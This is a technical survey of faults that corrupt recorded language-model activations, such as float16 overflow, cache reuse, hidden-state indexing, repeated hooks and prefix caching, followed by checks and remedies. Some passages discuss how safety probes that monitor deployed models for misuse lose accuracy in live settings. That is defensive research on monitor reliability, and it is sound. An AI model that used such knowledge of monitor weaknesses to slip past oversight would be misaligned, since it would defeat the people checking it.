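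Compression can be harmful even if it seems to preserve most of the information. Qasim and colleagues reduced the key and value projections from 64 dimensions to the 32 most important. This kept more than 95 per cent of what they call spectral energy, a measure based on squared singular values, but only 5 to 15 per cent of generated tokens still matched. Deleting entries also complicates recordings, because the columns of the attention weights no longer line up with positions in the text, so column 3 might refer to token 200.

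**Entries computed after a different prefix.** Systems that combine several language-model agents often pass text from one to the next. For example, one agent may write a summary that another reads after different instructions. Reusing the summary's cached keys and values would save time, but the model computed them after the first agent's prefix. In the first layer, keys and values depend only on the token and its position, so changing the prefix matters only if it shifts the summary's position. From the second layer on, they also depend on the prefix's content, because attention has added information from it to the residual stream.

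Geng and colleagues measured the effect on 200 summaries in Mistral 7B. Once adjusted for their new positions, the keys stayed close to the correct ones. The values kept roughly the right length but changed direction, most in the middle layers. A few tokens accounted for most of the change, some of them near the start of the reused text. Five other models, with up to 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

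The table shows how reusing these entries affected the agents' accuracy (in per cent). The last column gives the results for RelayCaching, which recomputes the entries most likely to matter and reuses the rest, usually more than 80 per cent.

| Task | Agents | Everything recomputed | Reused unchanged | RelayCaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (maths) | 2 | 85.97 | 40.33 | 84.84 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 4 | 84.69 | 53.68 | 85.17 |
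| MMLU (general knowledge) | 2 | 71.24 | 67.97 | 69.28 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 4 | 66.67 | 35.29 | 67.97 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 2 | 82.61 | 81.99 | 82.61 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 4 | 87.58 | 86.96 | 87.58 |

Programming was almost unaffected, but those runs used Qwen2.5-Coder 7B while the others used Llama 3.1 8B, so the difference may come from the model rather than the task. The large losses on GSM8K show that high average similarity between two caches doesn't guarantee similar behaviour.

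Geng and colleagues compared keys and values, not the residual stream. But each layer computes its values by multiplying the normalised stream by a fixed matrix, so wherever the values changed direction, the stream must have changed too. The change was largest in the middle layers, where researchers often place probes, and nobody appears to have tested how it affects them. If a deployed system reuses cache entries in this way, recomputing its text from scratch does not reproduce the activations from its original run.

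## Faults reported in research code and deployed systems

Bug reports and the technical appendices of research papers describe recordings that went wrong, or would have without a precaution. One well-documented case can show that a fault occurs and how it arises, but not how common it is, because nobody counts the projects that avoided the fault or never noticed it. People also report crashes and gibberish more readily than wrong numbers that look plausible.

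The Gemma 4 fault with exactly 7 padding tokens gave plausible output. The model normally answered a question about an image in a full sentence, but in the padded batch it only listed coloured rectangles. As atbolsh notes, this looks like ordinary random variation between answers. atbolsh got identical results in two library versions and saw the fault only with images. The trigger is still uncertain because the 7 padding tokens also brought this prompt to 289 tokens, and either number could be responsible.

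A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *Fine-tuning Gemma-4-E2B on MacBook M3* gives second-hand evidence of another fault, mentioning an open report that switching off the key-value cache can corrupt Gemma 4's attention. The user who asked for help had a training loss above 40, while random guessing would give about 12.5, so something in the set-up was probably broken. The thread doesn't establish that the cache setting was the cause.

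### Gemma 3 in float16

Some activations in Gemma 3 are larger than 65,504, float16's maximum. Suppose the residual stream at one position is (70,000, 3). In bfloat16, the first entry becomes 70,144, which is close enough for the model to work normally. In float16, it becomes infinity. The next RMSNorm divides both entries by the vector's root mean square, which is now infinite. The 3 becomes 0, and the first entry becomes NaN because it is infinity divided by infinity. Each output of the following matrix multiplication depends on both entries, so every output is NaN.

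Khatri cites a GitHub report of the overflow, filed by the user mobicham on 19 March 2025. mobicham also proposed a fix, but the proposal was closed in July without being added to Hugging Face's library. Users traced the overflow to Gemma's scaling of its embeddings, combined with large learned scales in the normalisation after each module.

Another user, gau-nernst, proposed scaling down the activations. This can work because RMSNorm removes any common factor, so (40,000, 30,000) and (4,000, 3,000) give the same normalised vector. However, a hook would then record the smaller values, so a probe trained on the original activations could give different answers.

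In *Regarding the issue of errors in inference when converting to float16*, LBJ6666 noticed the fault because the model kept repeating the same output. They were using float16 because older GPUs such as the T4 don't support bfloat16. NaN logits would explain the repetition, since software that picks the highest of many invalid scores may return the same token every time.

LBJ6666 found that only the text-only Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters worked normally in float16, but Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, reports overflow in all sizes from 1 to 27 billion in *gemma 3 how to run and fine tune*. The reports could both be correct, because Unsloth also looked at gradients and different texts may produce different peak values. Unsloth's workaround keeps activations in bfloat16, uses float16 only for matrix multiplication and does other operations, such as normalisation, in float32.

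Khatri meant to compare Gemma in float16 with the other formats, but every vector from the middle layer onwards and all the logits were NaN for every dataset and batch size. These made up four of the five tensors saved at each position. The fifth, the residual stream after the third layer, contained ordinary numbers, so a researcher who had saved only that tensor would have found no NaN in the file. However, at generated tokens those numbers were meaningless, because the model had chosen the tokens from invalid logits.

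Gemma 4 can overflow too. In one case reported on GitHub, a training run completed its first step and crashed on the second. Hooks showed that the first infinity appeared in the MLP of the first layer. The software had loaded the weights in bfloat16 but did the arithmetic in float16, so checking the weights' format would not have revealed the problem.

*Fix float16 overflow in Gemma4 vision pooler* (Bluear7878, 2026) describes an overflow in the part of the model that processes images. This part multiplies its features by the square root of their width and then standardises them. With a width of 1,024, a feature of 2,100 would become 67,200 and overflow float16, even if its standardised value would have been small.

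### The last entry in the hidden-states list

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested whether a probe for harmful requests still works on later models trained from the same base model. Tsatsos took the residual stream at each depth from Hugging Face's hidden-states list, and confirmed in the version 5.19.0 source code that, for Qwen2 and Llama, the last entry is the stream after the final RMSNorm, while the entries for earlier layers are the raw stream.

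RMSNorm removes almost all information about a vector's length. With learned scales of 1, the streams (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become about (0.85, 1.13). A plot of length against depth can therefore jump at the last layer even if the raw stream's length doesn't.

The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to an earlier layer's stream, to show which tokens the model scores highest at that depth. This can also go wrong, because the last entry in the list is already normalised and the method normalises it again. For the stream (3, 4) and learned scales of 1 and 2, normalising once gives (0.85, 2.26), but normalising twice gives (0.50, 2.65).

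Tsatsos chose the best layer separately for eight data splits in each of four model families, and only one of these 32 choices was the last layer. Repeating the analysis with a fixed earlier layer for each family gave nearly the same results, so the inconsistency did little harm in this study.

According to vLLM's page *extract hidden states*, the last-layer states that this serving engine exports do not include the final normalisation, unlike those in Hugging Face's list. A last-layer probe trained on Hugging Face's list and then run on vLLM's export will therefore receive a different vector, but one of the right length, and no error message will appear.

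### Hooks that run more than once

In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses, each a version of the logit lens with a learned correction, on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Training the lenses requires gradients, which take a lot of memory, so their software supports gradient checkpointing, which discards activations during the forward pass and recomputes them during the backward pass.

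Recomputing a layer runs its hooks again. If software recomputes each of GPT-2's 12 layers separately, a hook that appends to a list records layers 1 to 12 and then layers 12 to 1. A script that treats the 24 vectors as coming from two texts would assign the second 12 to the wrong layers. If the hook keeps a running total, it counts every text twice.

Pettyjohn and colleagues set a flag during recomputation, and their hooks skip recording while it is on. This works for hooks that only read activations, but a hook that overwrites them inside the recomputed part has to run both times. Otherwise, PyTorch would calculate gradients from activations that the original forward pass didn't use. Most probe studies avoid the problem because they use no-gradient passes, which have no backward pass. Pettyjohn and colleagues describe it as something their design has to handle and don't report any study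 that it spoiled.

In a looped model, a hook on a repeated layer runs several times during a single forward pass. Huginn-3.5B sends each token through the same group of layers 32 times by default. Rahbar (2026), in *The Ignition Index*, put a hook on the last layer of that group and collected up to 32 activations per input. The standard hidden-states output does not include these activations. A hook that saves its result under a fixed name would keep only the last one.

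Rahbar's two appendices place the hook on different modules, so anyone repeating the study has to check the code. The measured steepness of the rise in probe accuracy also depends on whether a researcher counts loops or layers. Rahbar got 234.8 across loops and 111.0 across layers. This difference may not mean much, because by Rahbar's formula the values imply that most of the rise takes place within about 0.02 of a loop and 0.04 of a layer, and the data contain only one measurement per loop or layer.

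### Models divided among several processors

A model too large for one graphics processor has to run on several. In tensor parallelism, each processor computes part of a layer's output. If four processors share a vector of 8,192 numbers, a hook on one of them may receive only 2,048, a mistake that is easy to spot from the length. In some layers, however, each processor computes a partial sum for all 8,192 entries. A hook that runs before the processors combine their sums gets a full-length vector with the wrong values.

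Fully sharded data parallelism, another common method, splits the weights across processors but gathers each layer's weights before using them. A hook therefore normally receives complete vectors, but only for the texts its own processor handles.

Pettyjohn and colleagues gather the pieces of each activation before passing it to a lens. *FlexModel*, an earlier library by Choi, Asif and colleagues (2023), does the same before it calls the researcher's own function, which can then treat the model as if it ran on a single processor. Gathering slows the forward pass, which in a test with 32 layers on four A100 processors took 0.12 seconds without hooks and 0.40 seconds with a hook on every layer. Also moving the activations to ordinary memory raised this to 6.07 seconds, or 2.63 seconds with a faster type of memory transfer.

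The software that distributes a model wraps it in extra modules, which can change the names of its layers. Pettyjohn and colleagues remove these wrappers, then attach hooks to every module whose name meets a condition. If no name does, the code attaches no hooks and raises no error. One condition printed in their appendix has an unfilled placeholder where the layer number should be, so it would match nothing in an ordinary model if copied unchanged.

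### Reused text in serving software

Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang process requests from many users that often begin with the same text, such as the operator's instructions. LMSYS's *Unified Radix Cache* (2026) explains how SGLang avoids recomputing keys and values for this shared text. SGLang stores the keys and values of earlier requests in a tree organised by token sequence. Before prefill, it looks for the longest stored sequence that matches the start of the new request and reuses those keys and values.

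The model therefore doesn't recompute the residual stream for the reused tokens. A worked example for vLLM on GitHub uses the request "The quick brown fox jumped over the dog", treating each word as one token. If the cache already contains "The quick brown fox", vLLM processes only the last four words, so an ordinary hook would record four vectors for an eight-token prompt. Even if the cache contains the entire prompt, the engine normally has to process at least one token to get the logits for the next token.

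Developers of vLLM-Omni said they effectively couldn't use prefix caching, in a report carried by Good First Issue, a site that lists programming tasks. Their system passes hidden states from one stage to the next and needs them for the whole text, but vLLM returned them only for the uncached part.

Missing vectors can also cause the software to assign the remaining ones to the wrong request. Suppose a batch contains request A, which has 8 tokens, 4 of them cached, and request B, which has 6 tokens, none of them cached. The model returns 10 vectors. If the software divides them by full prompt length, A gets its own 4 vectors plus B's first 4, and B gets only its last 2.

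Dutch-voyage (2025), in *[FIX] fix wrong indexing for hidden states when prefix-cache take effect*, proposed a change to SGLang that counts only newly processed tokens, which would give A 4 vectors and B 6. A commenter who tried it still received a single vector after sending the same request several times. This is expected, because correct indexing can't recover activations the engine never computed.

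A separate report about SGLang describes prompt activations that were attached to one or a few outputs in a batch, apparently at random. The user noticed that the code worked with one request at a time, so a test on single requests would have missed the fault.

vLLM now has an export feature that works with prefix caching. It uses the engine's support for speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the main model to check. Here, the draft model's place goes to a component that proposes no text of its own and only saves activations from the layers the user has chosen. It does this with a special attention layer that stores its input without computing attention, as vLLM documents. The activations go into the same paged memory system as the keys and values, so the engine can keep both for reuse.

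When a prefix is reused, this kind of export returns the activations computed for an earlier request, possibly in a batch of a different size. This helps anyone studying the deployed system, because the new tokens attend to keys and values from that earlier computation.

Stored activations can also be incomplete. LMCache's *Hidden states* describes a store that keeps them in chunks alongside the keys and values. The store returns chunks in order from the start of the text and stops at the first one missing either its activations or its keys and values. If the second of three chunks has no saved activations, the user gets only the first. This avoids joining chunks from either side of a gap, but a script still has to check how many tokens were returned.

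### Probes in live systems

Prefix caching matters most for probes that average over the prompt. Suppose the operator's instructions take up 1,000 tokens and a user's message takes up 50. One entry of the stream averages 1 over the instructions and 5 over the message. The probe would receive an average of about 1.2 in training, without a cache, but 5 in the live system, with the instructions cached, unless the software also retrieved the stored activations. A probe that reads only the last prompt token avoids this problem because the engine normally processes that token anyway.

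Khatri cites *Building production-ready probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) as an example of probes that monitor live systems for misuse. Developers typically train a probe once, under one set of conditions. In the live system, batch sizes vary with demand and the number format may be different. The effect on Khatri's sentiment and spam probes was small. Even at a strict threshold that allowed 1 per cent false alarms, the share of true cases detected changed by at most 0.34 percentage points.

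For probes that read generated text, Khatri suggests either batch-invariant decoding or running the finished text through the model again under fixed settings. The second option removes differences in rounding but not differences in what the model wrote, which caused most of the changed labels.

Changing the kind of prompt can worsen a probe's performance far more than changing the batch size. Tsatsos set each probe's threshold to catch 90 per cent of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the set used for training. At those thresholds, the four probes caught only 19 to 34 per cent of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, another collection.

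Both Khatri and Tsatsos also gave the models raw text, without the markers that a chat system adds around each message. In many chat formats, these markers are the last tokens before the model's answer. A probe that reads the end of the prompt would therefore use activations from different tokens in the live system than in training.

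## Checks to run before trusting a read-only analysis

Most of the faults described so far produce no error message, so a researcher has to look for them. The checks below need only a few dozen texts. They start with comparisons whose results must match bit for bit, because a tolerance means little if repeating the same run gives different results. They cover the three conditions for read-only analysis roughly in order: unchanged state, unchanged output and a matching run.

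The test batch should use the same settings as the main analysis and contain texts of different lengths, so that some need padding. In this pseudocode, `run` returns the logits and the recorded activations at the real tokens, and `==` means every bit matches.

```text
before = fingerprint(weights, buffers)                       # 1
A = run(batch, hooks on)
require: every number in A is finite
require: run(batch, hooks on) == A                           # 2
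require: run(batch, hooks off).logits == A.logits            # 3
require: run(batch, other padding token) == A                # 4
require: run(batch, other neighbours)[text 1] == A[text 1]   # 5
measure: run(text 1 alone, same width) against A[text 1]     # 6
measure: run(batch, wider padding) against A                 # 7
measure: run(batch, same tokens, with cache) against A       # 8
measure: run(batch, float32 copy of model) against A         # 9
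require: fingerprint(weights, buffers) == before             # 1
```

| Check | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fingerprint before and after | Updated batch-norm averages, rewritten weights | Dropout left on, forgotten hooks, old caches |
| 2. Repeat the run | Dropout left on, additions in a varying order | Errors that happen the same way every time |
| 3. Hooks on and off | Hooks that overwrite activations, recording options that switch the attention code | Wrong values saved from a correct run |
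| 4. Other padding token | Real tokens attending to padding | Shifted position indices |
| 5. Other neighbours | Shared quantisation scales, batch statistics, limits on experts | Effects of batch size |
| 6. One text alone | Rounding that depends on batch size, vectors assigned to the wrong text | Faults that depend on the padded width |
| 7. Wider padding | Shifted position indices, reading the wrong column | Faults at widths nobody tried |
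| 8. With and without a cache | Old cache entries, wrong indices for new tokens, misaligned records | Cache entries that only the deployed system reuses |
| 9. Float32 | Overflow, large rounding errors | Errors in the input, mask or hook that both runs share |

### How the checks can mislead

The fingerprint is a hash, a short code that almost certainly changes if any bit of the data changes. In PyTorch, it should cover `named_parameters()` and `named_buffers()` rather than `state_dict()`, which leaves out buffers that the model doesn't save to disk.

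Each of the first two checks catches some problems that the other misses. Batch normalisation in training mode gives the same output when the run is repeated, so only the fingerprint shows that its running averages have changed. Dropout doesn't change any stored numbers, so only the repeated run reveals it.

The hook comparison needs at least two different batches, run one after the other in the same session, because the `setdefault` hook described earlier works correctly on the first batch but overwrites the second. Matching logits still don't show that the saved values are right. A researcher can test those by writing the saved activation back into the same layer during a second pass over the same batch. The logits from the two passes should match bit for bit, but they usually won't if later code altered the saved tensor in place.

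For the fourth check, the script has to pass the original attention mask explicitly, because some scripts build the mask by looking for the padding token's ID and would treat its replacement as real text. In a causal model with padding on the right, the check succeeds even without a mask. A script that averages over all columns, including padding, would still be wrong, so it's best to compare the final averages too.

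The batch shape and the text's row should stay the same when the neighbours change, because a different row can also change the rounding. Mixture-of-experts models may fail the fourth and fifth checks because of rounding alone. The other tokens determine how many rows each expert processes, and that number can change which kernel runs.

A result of "no difference" is convincing only if the test could have detected one. For padding, the script should confirm that the array became wider and try several consecutive widths, since the Gemma 4 fault appeared at only one width. Kasa and colleagues recommend three conditions for accepting a correction: the effect disappears, the predictions remain accurate and varied, and a deliberately vulnerable version still shows the effect. For GPT-2, the vulnerable version could use left padding with positions numbered by column, and if that also shows no difference,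 the test is broken.

In the cache comparison, both runs have to process the same tokens, and their vectors have to be matched by each token's position in the sequence, not by their place in a list.

The float32 check should use a converted copy of the loaded model instead of downloaded float32 weights. If the published weights are in float32 and the main analysis rounds them to bfloat16, the downloaded weights differ from the ones analysed, and the comparison no longer isolates the effect of the arithmetic. The analyst also needs to confirm that the processor multiplies in float32. Kasa and colleagues found that a released library of batch-invariant kernels performs float32 multiplications at reduced precision unless the user patches it.

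### Exact equality and the noise floor

The first five checks keep the array shapes the same, so the tolerance should normally be zero, and any difference, however small, needs an explanation. Overflow can lead to NaN, which doesn't equal itself, so two identical runs containing NaN would appear to differ. The pseudocode therefore checks first that every number is finite.

The other four checks change the shapes or the number format, so some rounding differences are normal. The researcher therefore needs to measure a noise floor, which is how far the result moves under changes that shouldn't matter. Trying several batch sizes is a good start, since a single size may happen to add numbers in the same order as the original run. The researcher can also vary the width if the position indices are correct.

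The floor should be in the same units as the claim. If the claim is about a probe's accuracy, the floor should be based on how much the accuracy moves. If the claim is about which texts the probe gets wrong, the floor should be based on per-example agreement, because many labels can change with little effect on accuracy.

In Khatri's measurements at the last prompt token, changing the batch size typically moved the bfloat16 activations by a relative distance of about 0.01 or less. A distance of 0.3 after a change of padding would therefore be far too large to come from ordinary rounding.

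At generated tokens, a large distance often means that the two runs are processing different tokens. Khatri found that distances after the third layer formed two groups, one around 0.003 and one around 1. Counting every distance above 0.1 as a different token gave rates that differed by about one percentage point on average from those found by comparing the tokens themselves. It is better to save the tokens, but this threshold helps with old recordings that lack them.

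When the cause of a difference is unclear, repeating both sides of the comparison in float32 can show whether it comes from rounding. Float32's rounding steps are 65,536 times finer than bfloat16's, so a difference due to rounding should almost disappear. In Khatri's Gemma runs, the effect of batch size shrank about 10,000-fold. A structural difference, such as one caused by padding, remains in float32. When Kasa and colleagues changed the padding of left-padded GPT-2 classifiers in batches of 8, 20 of 192 labels changed in bfloat16 and 19 in float32.

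Small tests can also miss rare changes. If none of n independent texts changes its label, the true rate of label changes could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. Zero changes in 64 texts is therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 5 per cent, and ruling out a rate of 1 per cent takes about 300 texts with no changes.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a researcher has found a direction φ in the residual stream that seems to track politeness. Prompt A is "Could you close the door?" and prompt B is "Close the door." The researcher computes φ·h at the last token in bfloat16, with a batch size of 8, and gets 2.31 for A and 2.25 for B. Is A more polite by this measure?

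The researcher runs both prompts again at three other batch sizes, with the same padded width. All the numbers are invented.

| Batch size | Prompt A | Prompt B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.34 | 2.27 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 2.30 | −0.02 |
| 8 | 2.31 | 2.25 | 0.06 |
| 16 | 2.26 | 2.29 | −0.03 |

Changing only the batch size moves A's score by up to 0.08, which is more than the original difference of 0.06 between A and B, and the sign of that difference changes. These runs don't support the claim about A and B. If a third prompt, "Close the door, idiot," scores 1.10 in batches of 8, its score is 1.15 below B's. That gap is about 14 times the largest shift from batch size, so rounding isn't a plausible explanation for it.

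Suppose the researcher tests 200 pairs and finds an average difference of 0.06. In the table, A − B has a standard deviation of about 0.05 across batch sizes. If the rounding errors are independent between pairs, they shift the average by only about 0.05/√200, or 0.0035. An average difference of 0.06 is therefore well above the noise floor, although the same difference in a single pair was not.

A difference above the noise floor still has to pass the usual statistical test. If the difference varies across 200 pairs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the standard error of its mean is 0.3/√200, or about 0.021, so the choice of prompts adds much more uncertainty than rounding does.

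### Remedies and their costs

**Running one text at a time** removes both padding and the other texts in the batch, and it needs no special software. It is slower, mainly when generating text. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) reports 845 tokens per second with 10 requests running together and 931 with 11. Both work out to about 85 per request, so a single request would probably reach only about a tenth of the total speed. Prefill slows down less because a long prompt already gives the processor plenty of parallel work. For a probe study that reads a few thousand prompts and generates nothing, running them one at a time is usually the best choice.

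A researcher who needs batches can give every batch the same number of rows and the same width, including the last one, which is easy to forget. If 1,000 texts are split into batches of 32, the last batch has only 8 texts and needs 24 dummy texts to keep the same shape.

*CORUN* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to text generation. Its scheduler runs each prompt's prefill alone, then pads every decoding batch to a fixed number of slots, such as 256. It also stops the attention kernel from splitting a text's keys and values during decoding. On three large models, CoRun generated 15 to 324 per cent more tokens per second than batch-invariant kernels. The advantage depends on filling the slots. With only one active request, CoRun was slower than those kernels when it had more than 64 slots.

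CoRun relies on a text getting the same result in every row of a batch if the shape is fixed. Gond and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues both list ordinary matrix multiplication as having this property, but the logits in Kasa and colleagues' experiments changed slightly with the row. Different kernels or processors could explain the disagreement. In Zhao and colleagues' test, 32 prompts on each of the three models gave identical tokens and log-probabilities whether run alone or in a batch, but the models generated at most 8 tokens per prompt. Anyone who relies on fixed shapes should test on their own system whether moving a text to another row changes its result. The guarantee also doesn't extend to other hardware, kernel versions, number formats or ways of dividing the model among processors.

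**Batch-invariant kernels** always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines published a set for PyTorch. With such kernels, Kasa and colleagues got bit-identical results for all 64 test texts at different batch sizes, in both float32 and bfloat16. The kernels took about as long as ordinary ones at a batch size of 1 and 1.3 to 1.5 times as long for large batches.

Those times are for small classifiers, and language models that generate text can slow down much more. Gond and colleagues found that the deterministic mode of SGLang, which uses batch-invariant kernels, reduced throughput by 24 to 36 per cent on a fixed set of requests. For one decoding step with 32 requests, Zhao and colleagues measured 19.4 milliseconds with ordinary kernels, 88.4 with batch-invariant ones and 32.6 with CoRun. Decoding processes few rows at a time, so it probably slows down more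 when the software can't split long sums among cores.

Batch-invariant kernels also compute slightly different values from ordinary ones. In Kasa and colleagues' tests, switching kernels at the same batch size in bfloat16 moved one logit by 0.219 and changed 2 of 64 labels. Runs that use batch-invariant kernels agree with each other, but they don't exactly match a deployed system that uses ordinary kernels.

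**Verified recomputation.** LLM-42, a system built by Gond and colleagues, generates tokens with ordinary kernels and then checks them in groups. Suppose it has generated three tokens after a confirmed one. A second pass processes all four in a fixed shape and predicts the token after each. If its predictions match the first new token but not the second, the system keeps the first, replaces the second with the predicted token and generates the rest again. It also overwrites the cached keys and values with those from the second pass, because cache entries can differ slightly even when the tokens match.

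A hook in such a system would run in both passes and record some tokens that the system later rejects. Recording from the checking pass is better because its shape is fixed.

The main advantage of LLM-42 is that it does extra computation only for requests that need reproducible output. With one such request among 11, it produced 911 tokens per second, compared with 415 for SGLang's deterministic mode, which slows down the whole batch. In Gond and colleagues' tests on fixed sets of requests, LLM-42 recomputed at most 11 per cent of tokens when every request needed checking, and usually less than 3 per cent.

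Zhao and colleagues got less favourable results for LLM-42 with other models. It rejected 18 per cent of tokens from Qwen3 8B and 45 per cent from a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters. When every request was checked, it was slower than both CoRun and batch-invariant kernels. Gond and colleagues, however, found it faster than SGLang's deterministic mode in seven of eight workloads. Each group was testing its own system against a competitor, on different models, so neither result shows which would be faster for a new project. LLM-42 also can't yet share cached prefixes between requests.

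**Rechecking close decisions.** If only the labels matter, a researcher can recompute just the uncertain ones. Kasa and colleagues ran a GPT-2 classifier in bfloat16 with batches of 32, then recomputed the predictions with the smallest margins in float32, one text at a time. Recomputing 22 per cent of 1,274 texts found all 44 labels that differed between the two setups. For decisions based on a fixed probability threshold of 0.8, recomputing 4 per cent found 18 of 21 changes. The same method should work for a linear probe. It doesn't correct the scores of texts that aren't recomputed, and it can miss padding faults.

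**Re-encoding generated text.** Khatri suggests running the finished text through the model again. This takes only one pass, so it is much faster than generating the text again under controlled conditions. In one of Gond and colleagues' tests, a 512-token pass took about 0.05 milliseconds per token, or roughly 26 milliseconds in total.

Saving the token IDs as well as the text matters because a tokeniser may split the finished text differently from how the model generated it. The activations from rerunning the text also don't exactly match those from generation, since prefill and decoding round differently. This rarely matters for a probe, but it can matter when explaining why the model chose one of two nearly tied tokens.

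### A reference run or the deployed run

A float32 run with one text at a time is easy to reproduce, but few people deploy a language model that way. A critic could reasonably object that its activations don't represent the model as people use it.

This objection is weaker than it sounds if rounding is the only difference. A deployed model's activations for the same prompt vary because its batch size changes with the number of other users. Thinking Machines considers this the main reason hosted models give varying answers. Changing the batch size altered Khatri's Gemma activations at least as much as switching to float32 did. A float32 run is therefore a reasonable stand-in for a typical deployed run, at least when both process the same tokens.

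The objection is much stronger when the reference run changes more than the rounding. A deployed model may have quantised weights, put chat markers around each message or reuse cache entries computed after a different prefix. A reference run that leaves these out also leaves out part of what the researcher wants to explain. The reference run should keep the deployed model's weights, tokens, mask and position indices, and simplify only the arithmetic.

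A reference run is the better choice for general claims, such as the claim that a property is easy to read from layer 6. Other researchers can reproduce it, and it keeps noise from hiding small effects. The researcher should then repeat the analysis on a sample, using the deployed settings, to check that the finding still holds.

Researchers should test a safety monitor under its deployed settings first, because the false alarms and missed harmful requests that matter are those in actual use, including any that the deployed system causes. They should choose the threshold on data from that system, then use the reference run to find out which errors come from the probe and which from the software.

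Explaining one particular output, such as why an assistant gave a user a harmful answer, requires reproducing the run that produced it. If two tokens were nearly tied, a float32 run may choose the other one and so not produce the output being explained. Cankaya shows that exact recomputation is possible with ordinary inference software if someone has recorded the right information and the software doesn't add numbers in a random order. It doesn't require the same processor, because a program can imitate the arithmetic of several NVIDIA processors. However, few outside researchers will have records of the batches in which a company processed its users' requests. Without them, a researcher can feed the model the saved tokens and show how close the choice between tokens was, but can't recover the exact activations.

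### What a paper should report

Kasa and colleagues specify every experiment in a manifest, a file that records the model checkpoint, dataset, random seed and serving settings. For a study of activations, the paper or an accompanying file should give:

- **Model:** the exact checkpoint, any folding, centring or quantisation of the weights, and whether the model was in evaluation mode.
- **Software and hardware:** library versions, attention implementation, compilation, type and number of processors, and how the software divided the model among them.
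- **Recording point:** the module's name, whether the hook read its input or output, whether the values come before or after normalisation, and which passes and tokens the recording includes.
- **Input:** the tokeniser version, chat markers, truncation, padding side and width, attention mask, and the rule for position indices.
- **Batches:** their size, the order of the texts and the treatment of the last incomplete batch.
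- **Numbers:** the formats of the weights, the arithmetic and the saved activations, including any reduced-precision multiplication in float32.
- **Generation:** the decoding rule, random seed, cache settings and saved token numbers, and whether the activations come from the original passes or from re-encoding.
- **Checks:** which ones the researcher ran, on how many texts, and the results, including any that failed.
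- **Noise floor:** the changes used to measure it, its size in the units of the main result and, for claims about individual texts, the share of labels that changed.
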